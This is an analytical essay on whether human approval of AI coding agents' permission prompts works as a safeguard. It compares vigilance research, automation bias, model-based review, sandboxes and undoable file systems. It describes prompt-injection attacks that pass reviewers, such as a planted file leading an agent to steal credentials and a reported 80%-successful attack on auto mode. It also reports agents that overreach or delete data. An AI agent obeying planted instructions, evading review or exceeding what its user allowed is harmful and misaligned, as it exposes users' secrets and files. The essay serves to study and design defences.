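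Suppose, for illustration, that a developer sees 100 permission prompts a day and spends 20 seconds reading each, and that one prompt in 10,000 is malicious. A malicious prompt would then appear about once every 100 working days, after about 56 hours of reading.

Suppose also that the developer wrongly refuses 3% of harmless prompts, or three a day. The table compares a very good reviewer with one whose hit rate is 14%, about the overall rate at which participants noticed something wrong in Li and colleagues' experiment.

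| For every 10,000 prompts | Hit rate of 90% | Hit rate of 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts refused, on average | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 300 | 300 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | About 1 in 330 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Working days between justified refusals | About 110 | About 710 |

Even the very good reviewer makes more than 300 mistaken refusals for each justified one. The other reviewer would work for nearly three years, on average, before making a justified refusal, and might not find out that it was justified. The developer notices at once when a mistaken refusal holds up the agent, and so learns from everyday experience to refuse less.

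In this example, 56 hours of reading at $60 an hour costs about $3,300. If a successful attack costs $200,000, the reading pays for itself as long as it raises the hit rate by about 1.7 percentage points, leaving aside the cost of mistaken refusals. By the negligence formula, the developer ought to read. But a developer who spends 20 seconds reading may not be attentive for all 20 seconds.

### Bainbridge's ironies

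In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar mismatch in factories and on flight decks. She wrote that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, and must also supervise a machine that the company installed because it does the work better than the operator.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks, and operators will not watch it closely after it has worked well for a long time. Companies sometimes made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing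 what they are. A prompt that makes the user type "yes" instead of clicking probably has the same weakness.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. In plants run by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine must make decisions with very little information. A developer who looks up from another task to answer a prompt about an agent's fortieth step is in much the same position, because the agent took the first 39 steps.

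Skills fade as well. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by doing it manually, and that the next generation would lack their knowledge. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. By her argument, a reliable agent needs a user with more practice than the work itself provides, although vendors tend to present such an agent as needing less from its user.

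Bainbridge's description of the human monitor's job as "an impossible task" is too strong for some of the decisions an agent's user faces. She was writing about computers that follow specified rules faster than anyone can check them. She accepted that a person might still judge whether a computer's decisions were broadly acceptable, and an agent's user can do that when a request plainly does not fit the task.

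### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which others had treated separately. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the system didn't flag them (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission).

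People become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Developers create these conditions when they use an agent to free themselves for other work. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among both beginners and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Teams were susceptible too, so adding a second approver may not solve the problem.

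Experience can still reduce the effect a good deal, but it doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

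Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and are paid to get through many tasks quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the West Point military academy with the general public and found that participants rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Automation bias appeared in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other.

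These results suggest that automation bias depends more on the task than on a general human tendency to overtrust machines. They also show that people can trust machines too little. Someone who did so when answering permission prompts would refuse harmless commands, and the base-rate calculation shows how quickly such refusals add up.

Effort seems to be part of the reason people let an AI system's mistakes stand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. For someone overseeing an agent, approving a command takes one click, but refusing it means explaining what to do instead or doing the job by hand. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, so giving reviewers more time may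 not be enough.

### Experiments with language models

Most of the classic studies used machines that gave a reading or a recommendation. A language model also produces explanations, which might help people notice its mistakes or make those mistakes more convincing.

A trial with doctors in Pakistan tested whether training protects people from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors took part in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of instruction on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

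Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six patients, so if the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because they all had it. The training may have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison, but it did not prevent the errors from lowering scores.

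The other recent experiments study how people learn from an assistant's record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an OpenAI model. The researchers had secretly told the model which answer to argue for. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the instructions, the researchers warned all the students that the model might not always be correct.

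In the first experiment, 123 students found out the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been right changed students' minds 95% of the time, and the one that had been wrong four times in a row still changed them 61% of the time. The students felt unsure about the last question, so about 40% would have switched by chance, but the bad record still put them off less than one might expect.

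Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to how often people followed it. Jones and colleagues report that, overall, people followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. The answers were hard to check by reasoning, and the students had nothing to lose, so these rates will not carry over to commands on a work computer, though the need for feedback probably will. The attack in the running example leaves no visible sign, so the developer could approve ten like it and go on trusting the agent.

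Even with feedback, students whose assistant was consistently wrong could not tell why it kept failing. They rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). A user who notices that an agent has gone wrong may also mistake a compromise for an ordinary error.

Better displays do not always improve judgement either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's record of its steps. Participants given a long list of steps and summaries missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Dissanayake and colleagues, in whose study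 programmers missed most of the silent defects, think constant vigilance would defeat the purpose of delegating work. They want tools to help people recognise when the evidence is too weak for the conclusion they are about to draw.

### Counting a person as a safeguard

A vendor can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be perfect if there are others to back it up. Suppose an automated filter misses 10% of attacks, and a human reviewer working alone would miss 20%. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 2%, which looks like a strong defence.

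As in James Reason's Swiss cheese model, this works only if the failures are independent. If they aren't, the second number must be the reviewer's miss rate for attacks that got past the filter. The table shows how much the difference matters, again with invented figures.

| Situation | Filter misses | Reviewer misses of the remainder | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 10% | 20% | 2% |
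| The reviewer relaxes because of the filter | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| The same disguises fool both | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| The reviewer relaxes, and the vendor loosens the filter because there is a reviewer | 20% | 70% | 14% |

When the reviewer relaxes, three and a half times as many attacks get through as the vendor calculated. Out of every 100 attacks, the reviewer still stops three that the filter would have missed. In the third row, the reviewer adds nothing, even though they would catch 80% of attacks working alone. This could easily happen with a command that looks routine to both software and people.

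The last row is worse than having the strict filter and no reviewer. This can happen without bad faith when the vendor and the user each make a reasonable allowance for the other's checks. A vendor that wants to count the user as a safeguard should therefore measure how well people review with the filter on, and set the filter as if nobody would check its output.

A good filter also makes the reviewer's job harder by making attacks rarer. If it removes 90% of the malicious prompts in the earlier example and lets the harmless ones through, the base rate falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000. The developer then sees a malicious prompt about once in 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years. The prevalence effect suggests that their hit rate would also fall, even if they didn't know about the filter.

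### Attention as a budget

A filter can help the reviewer if it also removes harmless prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the choice of what to filter by treating attention as something each request uses up. Its results come from a simulation with an assumed pattern of fatigue, not from a study of human reviewers.

The model has a guard, which is software that gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. Actions with low scores run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. The person's reliability after ℓ requests is

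r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the person's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, labelled by hand and chosen to be difficult. The results for three capacities are below.

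| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard can let dangerous actions through by escalating too little, or by escalating so much that a tired reviewer approves them. If the guard's designer ignores fatigue and treats a missed disaster as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy on these actions is to escalate almost everything, but accounting for fatigue reverses that advice.

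The reversal follows from the model's assumptions, as Turan acknowledges. A reviewer who tires with each request will do worse as requests increase, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real people. The model also leaves out rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs. About two-thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, so the percentages in the table don't apply to everyday work, where nearly every prompt is harmless.

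The formula is still useful for seeing what a filter has to achieve. If a malicious prompt is equally likely to come at any point in the day, the developer with 100 prompts a day and a capacity of 25 has an average reliability of about 56%. If a filter forwards only 25 prompts, the developer judges all of them correctly, but can stop the malicious one only if it is among them. The filter therefore makes the developer safer only if it forwards more than 56% of malicious prompts. A filter that picked 25 prompts at random would forward only 25% of malicious ones, leaving the developer less safe than with no filter.

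Choosing which actions to forward also requires deciding what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Real people may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a vendor's default setting will probably prompt some customers too often and others too seldom.

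### What trained watchers have

Employers of pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners do a lot besides telling them to concentrate. This weakens the argument that professional developers can learn to be vigilant because these workers seem to have done so.

Some employers use tests to choose staff for monitoring work. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, the British Air Force used Mackworth's clock to recruit suitable people for radar work. *XRIndex* describes a short test for choosing X-ray screeners, which could help when organisers need many temporary staff for an event like the Olympics. The test measures how well people distinguish threats from harmless objects. But the rarity of threats mainly affects how readily people report them, so even a talented screener may become too quick to decide that a bag is safe.

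Employers can also organise work around the limits of attention. A half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's volunteers, so a supervisor can rotate people before they tire. Pilots and plant operators can practise on simulators. Bainbridge recommended this for rare emergencies, although she noted that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. A developer's prompts, however, arrive whenever the agent produces them, in the middle of other work, and stop when the job is finished.

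Airports go further and plant test items. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this is done to make threats less rare, give screeners the feedback that real threats almost never provide, and measure how well they are doing. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners learn at once whether they were right, and those who fall below a standard get further training.

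These measures do not make people reliable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though ordinary performance may be much better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted items did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine the same images, so planted items are not clearly the best remedy.

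An employer could try planting harmless imitation attacks among a developer's permission prompts. One a day would raise the apparent base rate of attacks from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, and the developer would learn immediately whether they had caught it. False alarms would probably increase too. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 6%, the developer would wrongly refuse six prompts a day instead of three. The tests would also cover only the kinds of attack the employer had thought of.

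Bainbridge opposed making a computer seem to fail more often than it does, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport screening tests avoid this problem because a fake gun in a suitcase does not suggest that the X-ray machine is broken. A fake malicious command, however, would appear to come from the agent, so it could make the developer trust the agent less. The developer might benefit from trusting it somewhat less, but too little trust would lead them to redo its work. The employer would therefore need to reveal each test as soon as the developer had answered it.

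Someone who uses an assistant at home has no employer to select them for the task, limit how long they spend on it or tell them which of last month's approvals were mistakes. Only the vendor is in a position to test whether they are paying attention, and it would have to persuade its customers to let it regularly try to fool them.

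## Which designs protect people who are not paying close attention

A test of this kind was part of Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default in August 2026. Instead of testing customers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

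If the design of permission prompts is at fault, other designs should protect the same inattentive people better. Vendors and researchers have tried several, and each has drawbacks for the user.

### Approving every action

The approval rate is the usual evidence that people click through prompts, but on its own it is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93% in March 2026, and by August it had reached 97%. If one prompt in 10,000 were malicious, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts, so users who approve 97% may even be refusing too many.

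The August announcement also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. People can reject a plan because they would do the job differently, but they have to read it first. According to the same announcement, nearly half of those who used Claude Code at a terminal (49.5%) had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

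The planted dangerous command is a more direct test of attention. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who worked quickly may have seen more prompts before the dangerous one. But a drop is also what we would expect from research on fatigue and rare events.

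The comparison has several weaknesses. The testers had no code of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a disguised one would presumably be harder for both people and models to catch. Most importantly, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side, even though a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

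Anthropic also benefits from the result, because interruptions limit how long an agent can work alone. The company says teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its other comparison, of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, is weaker. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes.

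Even so, a gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. The testers would also have added little to automated review. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both reviewers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have been expected to catch about 16 of the 116, so people and the model tended to miss the same commands.

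### What automated review misses

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no production system that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and cited this as evidence that people were indispensable. Four months later, one of the systems they had examined made automated review its default. They also objected that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool a reviewing model in the same way, and that objection still stands.

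Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, and sends riskier actions to the second model for review. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted in a file can't reach it directly. A separate check scans incoming text for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

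In Anthropic's March tests, the full system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few real cases, the true rate for those could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

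A wrong refusal does less harm here than it does with a human reviewer, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user, who is the weaker reviewer, then has to judge some of the hardest cases, though a run of refusals is at least a visible sign that something is wrong.

Anthropic also had outside companies test the system. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the latest Claude models had let through only 0.09% of attacks on average with no permission checks at all, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of what a reviewer adds, because its automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

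A fixed set of attacks also can't show how a system will hold up against someone who studies it. Later in August, the programmer Willison (2026) described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an attack on auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported as working 80% of the time. Willison had already accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted any version could stop a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program with a harmless-sounding name.

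The approved command in the running example poses the same problem for any reviewer, human or model, who sees only its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding. It works in four steps:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network connection.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
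3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

In one recorded case, a script meant to check a project's dependencies read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses. Caper blocked it. The attack in the running example would probably have produced much the same report.

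Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode. They wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed files, and paired each with a task that used the same command but had harmless code. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing systems. Caper blocked only one of the harmless tasks. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, the rate of harm was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems.

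These numbers come from Caper's developers, who wrote the first set of tasks around the problem Caper solves. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's own, so the auto mode results are a poor guide to the commercial product. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, so it cuts off the network. The user gives up some convenience, as with any strict sandbox, but doesn't have to judge code.

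### Who answers for a miss

When auto mode lets a harmful command through, the user can't be blamed for clicking to approve it. The vendor chose the reviewer, wrote its criteria, made it the default and measured how often it fails. Anthropic warns in its *permission modes* documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

The warning to review sensitive operations makes a user partly responsible for running an unsupervised agent on a live customer database. It helps the developer fixing a bug much less, because that is an ordinary task and the planted file made it sensitive without anyone noticing. People can follow the warning only if they know beforehand which operations are sensitive.

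For ordinary work on default settings, the vendor should therefore bear primary responsibility when the reviewer misses a dangerous command. Not every miss proves negligence, because no reviewer catches everything, and a vendor that replaces a reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands with one that misses 11% has made its product safer. But the vendor measured that 11% miss rate, so it can't call a miss unforeseeable, and it is best able to limit the damage.

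Users who turn off automated review take back some of the responsibility. So does an employer whose administrator turns it off for everyone, unless they replace it with something at least as safe. They need to know what the reviewer allows and why to make such choices sensibly. Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found sizeable gaps in transparency and user control.

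### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide once, before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages.

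The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and users decided on the rest. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent per person |
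|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review plus prompts | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Users' own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules protected people least because 114 of the 140 (81%) were "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the prompts came, participants approved two-thirds of the overreach. In 56 cases, participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action, but set the rule to "ask" and were later asked to approve it. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

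Choosing "ask" was reasonable where a category mixed wanted and unwanted actions. A rule against all spending, for example, would also have stopped the taxi the user had requested. None of the day's tasks required private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have interfered with them. Only ten of 35 people chose it, but people could not have known when they wrote the rule that no task would need private information.

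In the automated-review group, the model flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked what it flagged instead of leaving the decision to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Most people would find three blocked errands in 11 too many. A coding agent that can look for another way to do the task after a refusal would probably lose less of its necessary work.

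Yan's results apply better to overeager agents than to compromised ones. Nobody had tampered with the assistant, and the prompts described its actions accurately in plain language, whereas an attacker would try to disguise them. Some of the overreach was also arguably helpful. When the assistant offered to phone the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people asked to approve each action said yes.

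The participants had no money or messages of their own at stake, and they finished in about 11 minutes. Yan also assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomising. Among the people Yan assigned at random, the rules did even worse compared with approval of every action, but only 16 of those people wrote rules. The difference between the rules and automated review could be due to chance.

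People felt equally in control with all three designs, so a vendor that measured only satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the one that blocked 20 percentage points more.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox that kept the agent away from the stored credentials would have prevented the theft in the running example, without depending on anyone's attention or on a model's judgement of a command.

Accidents provide some of the best evidence on how such limits work in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so, between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project would, in principle, have prevented that harm. But a sandbox doesn't protect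 the files inside it, which the agent needs to change to do its work.

Sandboxes can break the tools people need for their work. The researchers linked 41 reports to sandboxes that suited the work badly, for example by blocking tests or preventing a project from building. When a command fails in the sandbox, many products offer to run it again outside, so users face another permission prompt and have more reason to approve it. Of six leading coding agents, one had no sandbox, three left it off by default, and two turned it on by default but offered to rerun failed commands outside it.

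Exceptions also accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 production systems let users set limits on what an agent could reach, but only two let them tighten those limits again. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during development work, which they attribute to a sandbox with overly broad permissions. A sandbox can therefore also fail through inattention when someone configures it. But the configuration is one decision that an employer can inspect and correct, rather than hundreds that nobody sees.

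The study of file damage found that the software around the model contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, the model's own errors to 168, and the user's handling of approvals to 105, with some overlap. In 80 of those 105, actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information. These proportions are rough, because people who post complaints in public have some reason to blame the product, and the researchers were building an alternative to it. They suggest that careless approval often contributes to these accidents but is rarely the only cause.

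### Changes that users can undo

Files that an agent had overwritten or deleted made up 83% of the damage in those reports. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, users could not fully recover what they had lost. The researchers' remedy was YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a list of what changed and can go back to an earlier state.

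Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code asked the user about one of the commands and ran the other ten, which did their damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted changes that looked like part of the job, such as the deletion of the source code after a deployment. Those changes were still waiting for the user's approval, so nothing had been lost yet.

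This design also interrupts people less. On 112 routine tasks, users of YoloFS would have had to step in 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about equally often with either. But somebody has to read the list of changes at the end. The researchers did not test whether people would do this carefully, and a tired user could accept a long list as quickly as a single command. The final review matters most when the agent is compromised, because it can't be relied on to undo the damage it was told to cause.

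No file system can take back a leaked password, a sent email or a payment. Leaks made up 17% of the damage in the reports. YoloFS handles leaks separately. When the agent tries to read a protected file, YoloFS stops it and asks the user about that file by name. A developer who sees that a setup script is trying to read the machine's access keys has a much better reason to refuse than one who sees only the script's name. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts in general should show whether the user can undo the action.

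### Plans and consequences

People seem to take plans more seriously than single commands, so a vendor could ask them to approve the plan and leave the steps to automated review. Claude Code already offers this. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, but doesn't edit source code until the user agrees. The first option for proceeding is normally to continue in auto mode. The user has one document to read, in ordinary language, when they are already thinking about the task.

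Reviewing an agent's plan helps users catch misunderstandings. If the agent intends to rewrite half the project to fix one bug, the user will probably object. But the review is unlikely to catch an attack that has not happened yet. In the running example, the agent might open the planted file only after the developer had approved a sensible plan that did not mention the setup script. Approving a plan protects against this only if a later check compares each action with what the user agreed to.

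A prompt that states consequences shows users that comparison as they decide on an action. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer harmful actions with such a prompt, but took longer to decide. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, however, they approved seven of 30 harmful actions, the same number as with a plain log of events. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file's contents passed through three other files.

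A system can also use the same evidence to block actions automatically. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files an agent made from which sources and checks the result against the user's instructions. Without the monitor, two small language models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack, compared with six and seven when it was on. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the monitor on.

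The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When the researchers removed part of the record and the monitor blocked whatever it could not trace, the share of harmless runs that succeeded fell to 76.7%. They propose sending uncertain cases to a person and telling that person on screen what is missing. This is a sensible use of people if there are few such cases.

### What to leave to people

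Each of these designs suits some actions better than others, so a vendor can use more than one. Anthropic's sandbox and auto mode, for example, work together. The table sorts actions by whether the user can undo them and whether only the user can tell if they are right.

| Kind of action | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Editing a project file | It goes ahead, and the user reviews the result |
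| Hard to undo and unnecessary for the task | Reading stored passwords during a bug fix | A sandbox prevents it |
| Hard to judge from the command | Running an unfamiliar setup script | It runs in isolation, and automated review checks the effects |
| Hard to undo, and right only if the user wants it | Sending a file of invoices to an auditor | The user decides |

Only the last row needs a prompt. Users therefore face few decisions, which matters because Anthropic's testers were already refusing far less after 50 prompts. They are asked only when a mistake would be serious and they know something the vendor doesn't. Wang and colleagues point to a research system that asks people only about risky actions. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2% less useful, but none of the products they examined had adopted the approach.

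The person then needs to see evidence, which for the invoices means the user's original instruction, the recipient, the file's contents and the source of the request. The surrounding software, not the agent, has to supply this record.

Users also need time to check each prompt. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time with the fullest display was 33 seconds per prompt. At that rate, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, and five would take less than three minutes. The agent can do other work while it waits, so that reading doesn't hold up the job. Refusing should also be as quick as approving.

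Finally, whoever relies on these decisions should measure them. An employer with 50 developers could plant two harmless imitation attacks for each of them and estimate the share that the group catches to within about ten percentage points. Two attacks are too few to judge any one developer, but the combined results are enough to show whether the group's approvals are worth counting as a safeguard. The employer should leave automated review on during the test and also count the other harmless actions that developers refuse.
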